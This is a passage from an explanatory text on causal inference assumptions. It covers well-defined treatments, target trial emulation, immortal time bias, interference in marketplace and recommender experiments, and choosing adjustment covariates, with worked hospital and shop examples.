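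Pearl's best argument is that science depends on effects of this kind. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, yet we readily talk about how tyre pressure affects a ride. Doctors lower blood pressure with many drugs, each with its own side effects, so by Hernán and Taubman's standard blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ. Such effects may also carry over between places better than the effects of policies. The effect of smoking on the lungs is a fairly stable biological fact, whereas the effect of banning cigarette advertising depends on how attentive people are to advertisements.

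Hernán was not persuaded. In a passage that Pearl quotes, he doubts that structural models are always scientifically meaningful, because different interventions often give different estimates. VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, took a position in between, calling a hypothetical intervention well defined if each person has a unique outcome (or a unique distribution of outcomes) under it, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to*, a response to a letter from VanderWeele and others, had complained that Hernán's side never made clear what an intervention is, and that in practice nearly all its teaching examples were things people can do.

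Blood pressure is a difficult counterexample for Hernán's side, and Pearl seems right that a variable's effect can be meaningful even if no intervention changes that variable alone. Estimating the effect is harder. Illness can make people thin and also kill them, and every other cause of a given weight can likewise affect survival in other ways, so the analyst has to know these causes and adjust for their other effects. A doctor choosing among drugs, diets and operations also needs to know the effects of each, since the effect of weight alone would not have revealed the dangers of the weight-loss drug Redux.

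The same disagreement arises over whether sex and race can be causes. Pearl blames the slogan "no causation without manipulation" for a taboo on calling them causes. In a structural model, sex qualifies as a cause because hormone levels, height and other things depend on it. Those who define effects through interventions reply that nobody can assign a person's sex or race, and that it is unclear what else would have to change with either one.

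Both camps can often accept a related question. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider black and white patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome who have equal access to a gentler form of ventilation but may receive different quality of monitoring. An analyst can ask how much better black patients would have fared with the quality of monitoring that similar white patients received. The treatment is then the quality of monitoring. This covers only one of the ways race might affect survival, but a hospital could act on the answer.

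### When an average over versions is useful

Splitting a treatment into its versions is not always possible or desirable. A patient who is deciding whether to have an operation but can't choose the surgeon wants to know how patients fare on average across the surgeons. A health service comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer also needs the average, since its best surgeon can't do every operation. Donor livers also differ in quality, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) notes, but it is still sensible to study transplants in general.

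VanderWeele and Hernan write Y(t, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment t, and K(t) for the version a patient would receive if assigned to t. The overall effect is then

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))].

It compares treating everyone, each with the version they would have got anyway, with treating no one. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the ordinary adjustment formula gives this quantity even when nobody recorded the versions. The first hospital's 40% is therefore correct as the share of severe patients who would die if that hospital treated all of them and kept choosing doses as it does now.

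The proof requires the covariates to include anything that affects both whether patients get treated and which version they get, even if it has no other influence on the outcome. Suppose 180 of the severe patients have insurance that pays for the full dose and 220 have insurance that pays for only half, and doctors treat 160 from each group. If the hospital treated everyone, 45% would get the full dose and 55% the half dose, and the death rate would be 41%, not 40%. The error is small here because treatment was common in both groups. Randomizing treatment removes this problem, because nothing then affects both the assignment and the version.

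The average effect also depends on how versions of the treatment and control are assigned. VanderWeele and Hernan warn that "treatment is better than control" is always a claim about the current ways of assigning versions, and that a rarely used version of the control could be better than every version of the treatment.

A vague instruction can describe more than one policy. "Exercise at least 30 minutes a day" might mean that everyone who exercises less than 30 minutes starts doing exactly 30, or that they adopt the range of durations found among similar people who already exercise that much. The two policies could prevent different numbers of heart attacks. In other cases, the estimated average effect corresponds to an experiment that nobody could run. In a study of 229 older adults, those scoring above 35 on a loneliness scale later scored 2.4 points higher on a 60-point depression scale,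 after adjustment. If the adjustment was sufficient, this estimates the average difference in depression scores between people randomly assigned loneliness levels drawn from those above the cut-off and people randomly assigned levels drawn from those below it.

### Emulating a target trial

Epidemiologists have a procedure for defining the treatment, called target trial emulation. The analyst first writes the protocol of a randomized trial that would answer the question, using only variables in the records, and then finds the counterpart of each part of the protocol in those records.

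| Part of the protocol | In the trial | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Confirmed diagnosis, no earlier use of the drug | Diagnosis code, no past prescription |
| Strategies | Full dose at admission, or no drug | Drug and dose on the admission chart |
| Assignment | Lottery, with patients aware of the result | Grouping by admission chart, adjusting for severity |
| Follow-up | From assignment until death or one year | From admission until death or one year |
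| Outcome | Death within a year | Date in the death registry |
| Contrast and analysis | Difference in death rates between arms | The same difference, from the adjustment formula |

A trial can estimate the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whatever patients do afterwards, or the effect of following it. If many patients stop taking the drug, the two effects will differ, and estimating the second requires extra assumptions even in a randomized trial.

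Developers of machine learning systems can use the same method. Gutman and colleagues propose starting a treatment recommendation model from a single decision, made at a well-defined moment, with a small set of options. Their example is choosing how much diuretic to give heart failure patients whose kidneys are failing. Fixing the moment rules out inputs that doctors would not yet have. It also narrows the search for confounders, because only what the doctors knew by then can have influenced their choice.

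Emulation prevents errors that analysts introduce themselves, mostly by letting eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up fall at different times. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022 had at least one such design error. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 75%. Emulation does not address unrecorded confounders.

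### Immortal time

One of these errors can make a useless drug appear to save lives. Suppose 100 patients enter a hospital and 20 die in the first week. Doctors then give 40 of the 80 survivors a drug that has no effect, and 10 patients die in each group of 40. An analyst who sorts all 100 patients by whether they ever got the drug finds 10 deaths among 40 treated patients (25%) and 30 among 60 untreated ones (50%).

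The untreated group includes all 20 early deaths, though those patients died before anyone could have treated them. The treated patients had to survive the first week to get the drug, so none of them could have died during it. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time.

Real estimates can change just as much. Hansford and colleagues describe work by Kuehne and others on a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. A naive analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning treated patients had the outcome at little more than half the rate of untreated patients. When the researchers emulated the design of an existing trial, the ratio was 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

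If treatment starts at admission, starting follow-up then is enough. If the strategies look identical at first, as in the week-long wait, analysts can use a method called clone-censor-weight. They copy every patient into both arms, so in the example the same 100 patients are assigned to both "drug after a week" and "no drug", and the 20 early deaths count in both. After a week, they drop each copy whose actual treatment doesn't match its arm. This leaves 40 survivors in each arm, 10 of whom later die. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 2, to represent themselves and one dropped patient, so both arms have 20 + 20 = 40 deaths per 100 and the false benefit disappears. The weights work only if the patients who stay resemble those who were dropped, given the recorded covariates.

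A related error is to count long-term users of a treatment as if they had just started it. An observational study of hormone therapy found a lower risk of coronary heart disease among current users than among non-users. A later randomized trial found a higher risk among women given the therapy. Women harmed by the therapy early on were less likely to be among the current users. Hernán and others reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women who started therapy with women who didn't, and found a raised risk similar to the trial's.

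### The TARGET statement

Readers can't spot such errors if a paper leaves out the protocol. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (2023) reviewed 200 target trial emulations and found that they often omitted necessary information. The TARGET statement, a reporting guideline written in response, appeared in *JAMA* and the *BMJ* in 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network.

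*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, presents a 21-item checklist. Its core items require researchers to specify each part of the target trial and explain how they reproduced it with their data, including where the match is poor. Researchers must also state the assumptions behind each effect and report how sensitive the results are to those assumptions. The checklist discourages the phrase "emulated trial" in abstracts because readers might think the patients were randomized.

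TARGET's developers started from 44 candidate items, consulted 18 experts and tried out a draft on 108 people. *PLOS Medicine* endorsed TARGET in October 2025 and asks new submissions to follow it (Lumbard, 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). Cashin and colleagues state that TARGET guides reporting and does not measure quality, so a study can report all 21 items and still fail to account for the patients' frailty.

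### Checking the definition

The first check is to audit the treatment records to see which doses patients got, when, from whom and for how long. This can be difficult. *Testing the Stable Unit Treatment Variance Assumption (SUTVA) Within Cochrane Reviews* (2025) found at least a dozen regimens under a single label in trials of antimicrobials for patients on ventilators, and the trials often kept poor records of when treatment stopped.

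When the records do not show which version of the treatment each patient received, an analyst can still assess how much this might bias the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a bias K, the amount by which the naturally occurring versions exaggerate the effect compared with the versions an intervention would deliver. The true effect is the effect under natural versions minus K. For severe patients at the second hospital, the effect under natural versions is −10 points and K is 40 − 48 = −8 points, so the true effect is −2 points. If the doses were unknown, someone would have to estimate K from their judgement of how the drug is used.

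If the versions are recorded, the analyst can split the results by version or by site. Among severe patients, the gap between 30% and 50%, with 160 patients on each dose, is very unlikely to be chance. Among mild patients, only 6 of 120 treated patients died, so a split would leave about three deaths per dose, too few to compare the doses. Sites also differ in their patients and nursing, so a difference in results between sites is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the treatment varied.

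The last check, which needs no data, is to show two competent people the written definition and ask whether they would do the same thing. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) gives a good standard: the choice of equipment, clinician or workflow should not change the patient's outcome. "Give the drug" fails because it doesn't specify the dose. "Lower the patient's BMI to 25" fails badly, as do many edits to a text or to a language model's internal activations.

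*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) observes that arguably no exposure meets the consistency assumption in the strictest sense, so researchers have to judge which variations in a treatment matter. Hernán's advice, quoted in lecture slides from Princeton University, is to specify versions of the treatment until "no meaningful vagueness remains". The slides' example starts with whether drinking fresh water kills, then narrows the question to water from the Broad Street pump, the source of London's 1854 cholera outbreak. The definition needs to name the pump because the source of the water affects the risk of death, but it can omit details that don't, such as the colour of the cup.

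## Finding out whether treating one unit affects another: the no-interference assumption

A treatment can affect people who never receive it, even when its definition specifies the dose and timing. Randomizing individuals does not prevent this interference. It makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but afterwards they still share nurses, infections or a shop's stock.

Interference matters most to someone choosing a policy for everybody. That person wants the total average treatment effect,

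E[Yᵢ(1, …, 1)] − E[Yᵢ(0, …, 0)],

which is the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment minus the average if no one does. A trial that treats half the population observes neither situation, because its treated people live among untreated ones and the other way round.

### How one person's treatment reaches another

Contagion is the oldest example of interference. Suppose 20% of people catch flu if nobody is vaccinated and almost nobody does if everyone is. In a trial that vaccinates half of them, 12% of the unvaccinated and 4% of the vaccinated might fall ill, because the vaccine also slows the spread. The trial would show a benefit of 8 percentage points, but vaccinating everyone would reduce illness by nearly 20. Hospital infections work the same way.

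Treating one unit can also affect others through social contact. If a new feature makes some users of a social network post more, their friends have more to reply to and so post more too.

Competition usually biases the estimate in the opposite direction. When a treatment helps some people get a scarce thing, others go without, and the comparison counts both the gain and the loss as benefit. But the direction can be hard to guess. In *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, Wang describes a hypothetical A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions of a product) of a new ranking for eBay auctions. The old ranking puts the auctions that end soonest at the top. Users with the new ranking take more interest in good items early on, but users with the old one see those items at the top just before the auctions close, and many of them buy. The control group therefore gets credit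 for sales that the new ranking helped to produce.

Software adds a fourth route for interference. If one model serves both halves of a test and retrains on data from both, treated users' clicks change what untreated users see.

### A shop with 200 items

A hypothetical marketplace has 2,000 users and 200 items. With the old ranking, 10% of users try to buy something, and with the new one, 15% do. The company gives the new ranking to a random half of its users.

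Of the 1,000 treated users, 150 try to buy, and of the 1,000 untreated users, 100 do. There are only 200 items for these 250 people, so if everyone who tries has the same chance, 80% succeed, and 120 treated users (12%) and 80 untreated users (8%) get an item. The new ranking seems to raise sales by half. But if all 2,000 users saw the old ranking, 200 would try to buy and all 200 items would sell. If they all saw the new ranking, 300 would try to buy but still only 200 items would sell, so the true effect on sales is zero.

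| Share of users with the new ranking | Treated users who buy | Untreated users who buy | Difference | Items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | – | 200 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8 points | 200 |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 200 |
| 90% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.4 points | 200 |
| 100% | 10% | – | – | 200 |

A bigger test would not help. With 2 million users and 200,000 items, the company would still estimate 4 points, with a much narrower confidence interval. Treating fewer users makes the estimate slightly worse here. It barely affects the untreated users, but the few treated users then compete mostly with untreated users, who are less eager to buy.

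The size of the error depends on the stock. With 300 items or more, everyone who wants to buy one can, and the test correctly measures a gain of 5 points. With 250 items, the test also measures 5 points because there is just enough stock for both groups, but a full rollout would raise sales only from 200 items to 250, a gain of 2.5 points.

### What happened at eBay and Airbnb

Blake and Coey (2014), in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*, found that the ordinary comparison of treated and untreated users in an eBay experiment exaggerated the effect of marketing emails about twofold. Only one bidder wins an auction, so a user who bids because of an email may take the item from a user who wasn't sent one. According to *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020), Blake and Coey corrected for this by keeping only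 auctions where most bidders belonged to the same arm of the test and comparing auctions instead of users. This correction addresses competition within an auction, but a bidder who loses one auction can still move on to another and affect the outcome there.

Airbnb measured interference more directly by running two versions of the same experiment side by side. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of booking fees on 2,602,782 listings over six days in March 2019. Guests paid higher fees on treated listings than on control listings. The researchers grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session into clusters of at most 1,000. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee policy.

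Assigning treatment listing by listing gave an estimated effect of −0.345 bookings per listing, while assigning it by cluster gave −0.277. The difference is 19.8% of the first estimate (95% confidence interval about 11% to 29%). It probably arose because guests who saw both treated and untreated listings switched from the more expensive ones to the cheaper ones. Hosts probably weren't copying one another, since only 21.3% of them had looked at even one other listing in their own area during the month before. Holtz and colleagues treat the 19.8% as a minimum because guests also compare listings from different clusters, so some interference remains in the second estimate.

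Whether scarce stock causes interference depends on which side of the market a company randomizes. It does in the shop above, where the company randomizes buyers. If a company randomizes sellers, extreme scarcity removes the interference, because every listing sells whatever its fee. The Airbnb estimates fit this pattern (12% of the effect was due to interference where listings were scarce and 29% where guests were scarce), but the difference was not statistically significant.

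An exaggerated effect can lead to the wrong decision. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show that in price experiments the estimated change in profit can have the wrong sign. Suppose each seller sells 100 units at $10, and would sell 95 at $11 if everyone raised the price. Ignoring costs, the rise brings in $1,045 per seller instead of $1,000. If only half the sellers raise the price in a test, some customers switch to the cheaper sellers, so treated sellers might sell 90 units and untreated ones 105. Treated sellers then bring in $990 each and untreated ones $1,050, so the company rejects a price rise that would have earned it more money.

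### Recommenders that learn from both arms

A recommender system, the software that picks videos or products for each user, usually keeps retraining on what users watch or buy. When a company tests a new algorithm against an old one, both typically train on the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They point out that sharing data violates both halves of SUTVA. Users affect each other through the data, and "the new algorithm" has hidden versions, because the version trained partly on the old algorithm's data differs from the one the company would launch.

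The researchers looked for the bias in a test on a large recommender with millions of users. A quarter of the countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content, and the rest kept the existing one. Among the untreated countries, viewing of recently published content was also higher where tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. Among treated countries there was almost no such relationship. This is consistent with the treatment affecting untreated countries through the shared data, though the researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison of countries is not fully rigorous evidence.

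Treating only a small share of users reduces this problem for the untreated users but makes it worse for the treated ones. Some researchers consider the problem mild because it should only make the two groups more alike. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) takes this view of a field experiment on a video platform, where only 10% of users received the treatment. It argues that these users contributed little to the shared training data and that any leakage would make the estimated effect too small. That is reasonable for the untreated users, but the treated users' recommendations came from a model that had learned mostly from untreated users.

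When two algorithms share data during a test, the worse one can win. Suppose viewers enjoy video A 50% of the time and video B 60% of the time. An exploring algorithm shows a random video to one viewer in ten and the video with the best record so far to the rest. It therefore identifies B as the better video, and 59.5% of its viewers enjoy what they see. A greedy algorithm always shows the video with the best record so far. If it runs alone, it may stop showing B after a few early failures and stay at 50% permanently. In a test with shared data, the exploring algorithm keeps collecting evidence about B. The greedy algorithm uses that evidence to choose B without having to show random videos itself, so 60% of its viewers enjoy what they see.

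Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove a general version of this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. They measure an algorithm by its regret, the total it loses over T rounds compared with always making the best choice. When run alone, the greedy algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to T. When it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, its regret stays below a constant, while the exploring algorithm's can grow like log T. The test therefore favors the greedy algorithm, even though it performs worse alone. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data leaves the ranking correct. The results are for simplified algorithms, and nobody knows how often companies have launched the wrong recommender for this reason.

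Giving each algorithm only its own data prevents interference through shared data but leaves both with less to train on, especially the one with fewer users. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tests a compromise at a company whose software bids for advertising space while a web page loads. Two models each choose an advertisement and a price, and only winning bids enter the training data. The new model trains on one of the old model's records only if it would have ranked that advertisement near the top and the old model's bid was not much higher than its own would have been. In live use, models trained this way stayed closer in clicks and costs to a reference model free of interference than models that shared all their data or none of it. The best cut-offs varied with the setting, so each company would have to search for its own.

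### Randomizing whole groups or whole periods

The shop's problem disappears if the company has 20 towns, each with its own 2,000 users and 200 items, and gives the new ranking to everyone in 10 of them. Every town sells all 200 of its items, so the test correctly shows no effect. This design, called cluster randomization, works to the extent that people interfere with each other within clusters and not across them.

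Randomizing by cluster makes the estimate less precise, because the test now compares 20 towns instead of 40,000 users. At Airbnb, the arm randomized by cluster had three times as many listings as the other arm but almost the same standard error. Holtz and Aral simulated bookings on 8,855 real listings in and around Miami. Pairing similar clusters and then randomizing by cluster cut the bias by up to 62% but raised the typical total error, which includes chance variation, by up to 75%. A company looking for an effect of half a percent may therefore prefer the more precise estimate, even though it is more biased.

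Choosing the clusters also involves a compromise. eBay has tested price advice for sellers by randomizing about 10,000 categories of goods, because people shopping for a phone rarely buy shoes instead. According to Wang, narrower categories would have let buyers switch between arms, and broader ones would have left too few units to compare. Some categories sell far more than others, so chance alone could make one arm look better. Adjusting for each category's pre-experiment sales reduced this noise more than tenfold.

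In online advertising, the natural cluster is a single auction. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) considers assigning all bidders in an auction to the same arm. An advertiser who spends more in treated auctions may still have less left for untreated ones, so the paper also considers giving each advertiser a separate budget for each arm.

A switchback experiment switches the whole market between the old version and the new one in random order. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so treated and untreated users never compete. However, the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Airbnb guests often visit several times over days or weeks before they book, and a guest may find a listing under one version and book it under the other. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare. Users may also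 dislike a site that keeps changing.

Two-sided randomization assigns both buyers and sellers at random and applies the treatment only when a treated buyer meets a treated seller. Holtz and colleagues note that this reduces bias without much loss of precision, but that many treatments can't be applied this way. For instance, a tool that helps hosts set prices can't be on for some guests and off for others.

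### Modelling exposure

Researchers can try to describe interference instead of preventing it. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference with Interference*, assume that people affect each other within groups but not between them, and randomize in two stages. The first stage randomly assigns each group a share of its members to treat, and the second randomly selects which members get the treatment.

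Suppose the marketplace company does this with its towns, treating 10% of users in some and 90% in others, and gets the results in the table above. In the 90% towns, the purchase rate is 3.4 percentage points higher among treated users than among untreated users, which is the direct effect at that share. Among untreated users, the rate is 2.6 points lower in the 90% towns than in the 10% towns, which is the indirect effect. The rate across all users is 10% in both kinds of town, so the overall effect is zero. A single test in one town with half the users treated could not have separated these effects.

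*Estimating Average Causal Effects under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2017) allows for more complicated connections. The researcher chooses an exposure mapping, a rule that turns everyone's treatments into the few conditions that matter for one person. In a social network, the conditions might be "treated, and so are all my friends" and "untreated, and so are all my friends". Because the experimenter ran the lottery that assigned treatments, each person's probability of ending up in each condition is known. Weighting people by one over the probability of the condition they ended up in corrects for some being more likely than others to end up in it.

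If a coin flip decides each person's treatment, someone with three friends has a 1 in 16 chance of the first condition and gets a weight of 16. Someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance, so popular people rarely appear in the comparison, and one who does can dominate it because of the large weight. In the Miami simulation, the average listing had 174 competitors, and coin flips would almost never treat nearly all of them. Assigning treatment by cluster makes such conditions far more common. Even then, Holtz and Aral found that adding an exposure model improved the estimates slightly at best and sometimes made them worse.

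The mapping is also an assumption. If friends of friends matter and the rule ignores them, the weights correct for the wrong thing.

### What an ordinary estimate means under interference

Often nobody knows who affects whom, and the only result available is a plain comparison of treated and untreated people. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2021), in *Average Treatment Effects in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, worked out what it estimates. Write Yᵢ(t, Z₋ᵢ) for person i's outcome under treatment t when everyone else has the treatments Z₋ᵢ that the lottery gave them. The comparison estimates

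E[Yᵢ(1, Z₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, Z₋ᵢ)],

averaged over people and over the possible results of the lottery. This is the effect of changing one person's treatment while everyone else keeps theirs.

In the shop, someone who gets the new ranking while half the other users have it is 4 points more likely to end up with an item. This effect is real, but the company can't use it to predict what happens when everyone has the new ranking. It also depends on the share of users treated, and would be 4.8 points if that share were 10%.

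The result requires interference to be limited enough that the average number of others with whom a person shares at least one source of influence grows more slowly than the number of people in the study. A study of many separate towns satisfies this, but a study of one town where all users compete for the same 200 items does not. The usual standard errors can also be too small, because people who influence each other do not provide independent evidence.

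### Checking for interference

The most informative check is to vary the treated share. Without interference, untreated users should do equally well whether 10% or 90% of the others have the treatment. In the shop, the untreated users' rate falls from 9.5% to 6.9% as that share rises, and total sales stay the same. Li and colleagues propose a version for companies that already launch new algorithms in stages. If overall results get worse as more users move to the algorithm that looked better in the test, that algorithm is probably the wrong choice.

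A test that treats at most half of users can miss interference. With 250 items in the shop, untreated users buy at a steady 10% as the treated share rises from zero to 50%, because there is enough stock for everyone. Shortages start only above 50%. A company that tried 1%, then 10%, then 50% would see no interference and expect a full rollout to sell 100 more items, twice the real gain.

Another check compares outcomes among untreated people with different numbers of treated friends or competitors. Among untreated users with the same number of friends, the lottery determines how many of those friends are treated, so a difference in outcomes between users with many treated friends and users with few suggests interference. The comparison has to hold the number of friends fixed because sociable people differ from solitary ones in other ways. It also requires a reasonable guess about whose treatment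 could affect whom.

Running two experimental designs at once, as Airbnb did, tests for interference without a complete map of which units affect each other. But such tests need a great deal of data. Even with over two and a half million listings, Airbnb could not tell whether interference made up a tenth of its estimate or nearly three tenths. A small experiment that finds no difference between designs is therefore weak evidence that there is no interference.

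The hospital has only its old records. It could use them to compare deaths among untreated patients between weeks when doctors gave the drug to many others on the ward and weeks when they gave it to few. But doctors didn't set those shares at random. They use the drug more in weeks with more severe cases, when the nurses are also busier, and that could raise deaths among untreated patients even if the drug had no effect on them. The analyst would have to adjust for how ill the rest of the ward was, as well as for each patient's own severity.

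## Choosing what to adjust for: the ignorability assumption

In the hospital example, adjusting for severity works only if ignorability holds given severity, and the records alone can't confirm that. An analyst has to find out how the doctors chose treatments and then work out which covariates to adjust for.

### Asking the people who assign the treatment

Gutman and colleagues suggest asking clinical experts which factors plausibly affected treatment decisions at the time, and which of those could also have affected the outcome. Any factor that meets both criteria is a potential confounder. The list is usually manageable because people weigh only a few things when they decide, though they may not be aware of all of them. For instance, doctors may not notice that they are quicker to treat patients whose relatives are at the bedside.

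An analyst can partly check the doctors' answers against the records by fitting a model that predicts who got the treatment and showing the doctors which variables it relies on. If it relies heavily on one that they say they ignore, either the data or their account needs rechecking.

The analyst then draws a causal graph, lists the paths that could create a misleading association, chooses covariates that block them, and notes any confounders missing from the records. If an important confounder is missing and the records contain no good substitute, Gutman and colleagues advise obtaining data on it or switching to a completely different analysis.

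### The back-door criterion

Suppose the doctors' answers lead to a graph with these arrows:

- severity → treatment, and severity → death
- age → severity, and age → death
- insurance → treatment, and insurance → heart scan before admission
- family history → heart scan before admission, and family history → death
- doctor on duty → treatment
- treatment → fever the next day → death

A back-door path is a route between treatment and death that begins with an arrow pointing into treatment. After that it can follow arrows in either direction. This graph has three:

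1. treatment ← severity → death
2. treatment ← severity ← age → death
3. treatment ← insurance → scan ← family history → death

Adjusting for a variable on a path closes the path, unless the variable is a collider there. A collider keeps the path closed, and adjusting for it, or for something it affects, opens the path.

Under the back-door criterion, which Judea Pearl published in 1995, a set of covariates is sufficient if the treatment affects none of them and adjusting for all of them leaves every back-door path closed. If the graph is right, ignorability then holds given those covariates.

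Adjusting for severity alone is sufficient. It closes the first two paths, and the scan, a collider, already closes the third. Adjusting for both severity and age also works. Age alone fails because the first path stays open. Severity and the scan fail because adjusting for the scan opens the third path, though also adjusting for insurance or family history would close it again.

Once the graph exists, an ordinary graph algorithm can find a valid set without a language model, as *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) points out. The paper also mentions a published grading program for such problems that didn't enforce the first condition, so it could have accepted a set containing a variable like next-day fever.

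The hard part is drawing the right graph, especially deciding which arrows to leave out. This graph has no arrow from frailty to treatment. If doctors did consider frailty when choosing a treatment, and frail patients die more often, there is a fourth back-door path that no recorded variable closes.

### Variables that do damage

Next-day fever is a mediator. Suppose that, with or without the drug, 60% of severe patients who have a fever the next day die, as do 20% of those who don't. Of the 320 treated severe patients, 160 still have a fever, and of the 80 untreated ones, 60 do. The death rates are then 40% with the drug and 50% without it, as before. But an analyst who compares only patients with the same temperature finds that treated and untreated patients die at the same rate, and so misses the drug's 10-point benefit.

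Adjusting for a variable measured before treatment can also bias the estimate, as the scan example shows. In a hypothetical group of 400 equally ill patients, there are 100 in each combination of insurance status and family history, and the drug has no effect. Doctors treat 80% of insured patients and 20% of the others. Of patients with a family history, 40% die, compared with 10% of the rest. The death rate is 25% in both the treated and untreated groups, so the raw comparison correctly shows no effect.

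Now suppose everyone who is insured or has a family history gets a scan. Among scanned patients, 27% of the treated and 35% of the untreated die, while among unscanned patients the rates are equal. The rates differ among scanned patients because the untreated ones are probably uninsured, and uninsured patients are scanned only if they have a family history. Adjusting for the scan therefore makes a useless drug seem to prevent about 6 deaths per 100 patients.

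In *Healthcare Utilization is a Collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) warn about collider bias in research that reuses health records. An analyst can condition on a collider without including it in any model, by studying only people who used a certain service.

The doctor on duty is an instrument, a variable that affects treatment and is related to the outcome only through treatment. Adjusting for an instrument makes estimates less precise and can magnify the bias from an unrecorded confounder. Suppose again that the drug does nothing, and that 40% of frail patients and 10% of others die. Two doctors each see 100 frail patients and 100 others. An eager doctor treats all of the frail patients and 80% of the others, while a reluctant doctor treats 20% of the frail patients and none of the others.

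Without any adjustment, 28% of treated patients die, compared with 22% of untreated patients, so confounding by frailty makes the treatment falsely appear to raise mortality by 6 percentage points. Adjusting for the doctor increases this false effect to 17 points. Most of the variation in treatment came from which doctor was working, which did not bias the comparison. Holding the doctor fixed removes that variation and leaves variation that comes largely from frailty.

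Gutman and colleagues offer a set of questions for people who can't draw a full graph of hundreds of variables:

| Does treatment affect it, or does it come after treatment? | Does it affect treatment? | Does it affect the outcome? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Leave it out |
| No | Yes | Yes | Adjust for it |
| No | No | Yes | Include it, since it can make the estimate more precise |
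| No | Yes | No | Leave it out |
| No | No | No | Usually leave it out |

They describe this as a simplification, and the scan is a case where it can go wrong. The questions also cover variables that stand in for a cause of treatment or of the outcome. The scan stands in for both insurance and family history, so someone who followed the table literally would adjust for it.

### Why predictive accuracy picks the wrong variables

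Machine learning developers usually keep a variable if it improves predictions on held-back records. Among the 400 severe patients, predicting death for those with a next-day fever and survival for the rest is right 69% of the time, compared with 58% for the best prediction from treatment alone. Once the model includes fever, adding treatment doesn't improve its predictions, so an automatic procedure would keep fever, which is the mediator, and might drop the treatment.

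The same approach can discard a confounder. A covariate that raises the risk of death by 2 points hardly improves predictions. But if nearly all treated patients have it and hardly any untreated ones do, leaving it out biases the estimate by almost 2 points, a large error when the true effect among mild patients is 5 points. Choosing the variables that best predict treatment doesn't solve the problem either, because the doctor on duty would be among them.

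Tjandra and colleagues think that developers with limited clinical knowledge are especially likely to make these mistakes. For instance, dose strength and hospital room number can improve a model's predictions, but dose belongs in the definition of the treatment, and a room number that predicts infection is a sign of interference. For mediators, they advise consulting the graph and using only predictors measured before treatment and follow-up.

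The role of a variable can also differ between hospitals. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to certain rooms, and the doctors there prescribe more of the drug, room number is a stand-in for real confounders and may be worth adjusting for. Room number could have the same predictive accuracy at a hospital where it isn't a stand-in for confounders.

### More covariates, and stand-ins for missing ones

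Adjusting for more covariates can increase bias even when all of them are confounders, so a long list of covariates does not guarantee ignorability. Suppose severity makes the drug look 10 points worse than it is and wealth makes it look 8 points better. The raw comparison is off by only 2 points, but adjusting for severity alone leaves the 8-point error from wealth.

Gutman and colleagues note that adding more patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to hidden confounding, but measuring the missing confounder may reduce it. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, also warn that large datasets have serious statistical pitfalls.

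Sometimes the records contain a proxy, a variable that carries information about the missing confounder. Gutman and colleagues use two blood measurements, hematocrit and hemoglobin, as proxies for congestion (fluid build-up) in heart failure patients. How much a proxy helps depends on how closely it follows the confounder.

Suppose the drug does nothing, and doctors treat 150 of 200 frail patients and 50 of 200 others. As before, 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others die. Confounding by frailty makes the drug appear to raise the death rate by 15 percentage points. The chart doesn't record frailty, but it does record who uses a walking frame.

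| Frail patients who use a frame | Other patients who use a frame | Bias left after adjusting for frame use |
|---|---|---|
| No data on frames | No data on frames | 15 points |
| 80% | 20% | 10.5 points |
| 95% | 5% | 3.6 points |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

A proxy that is right four times out of five removes less than a third of the bias.

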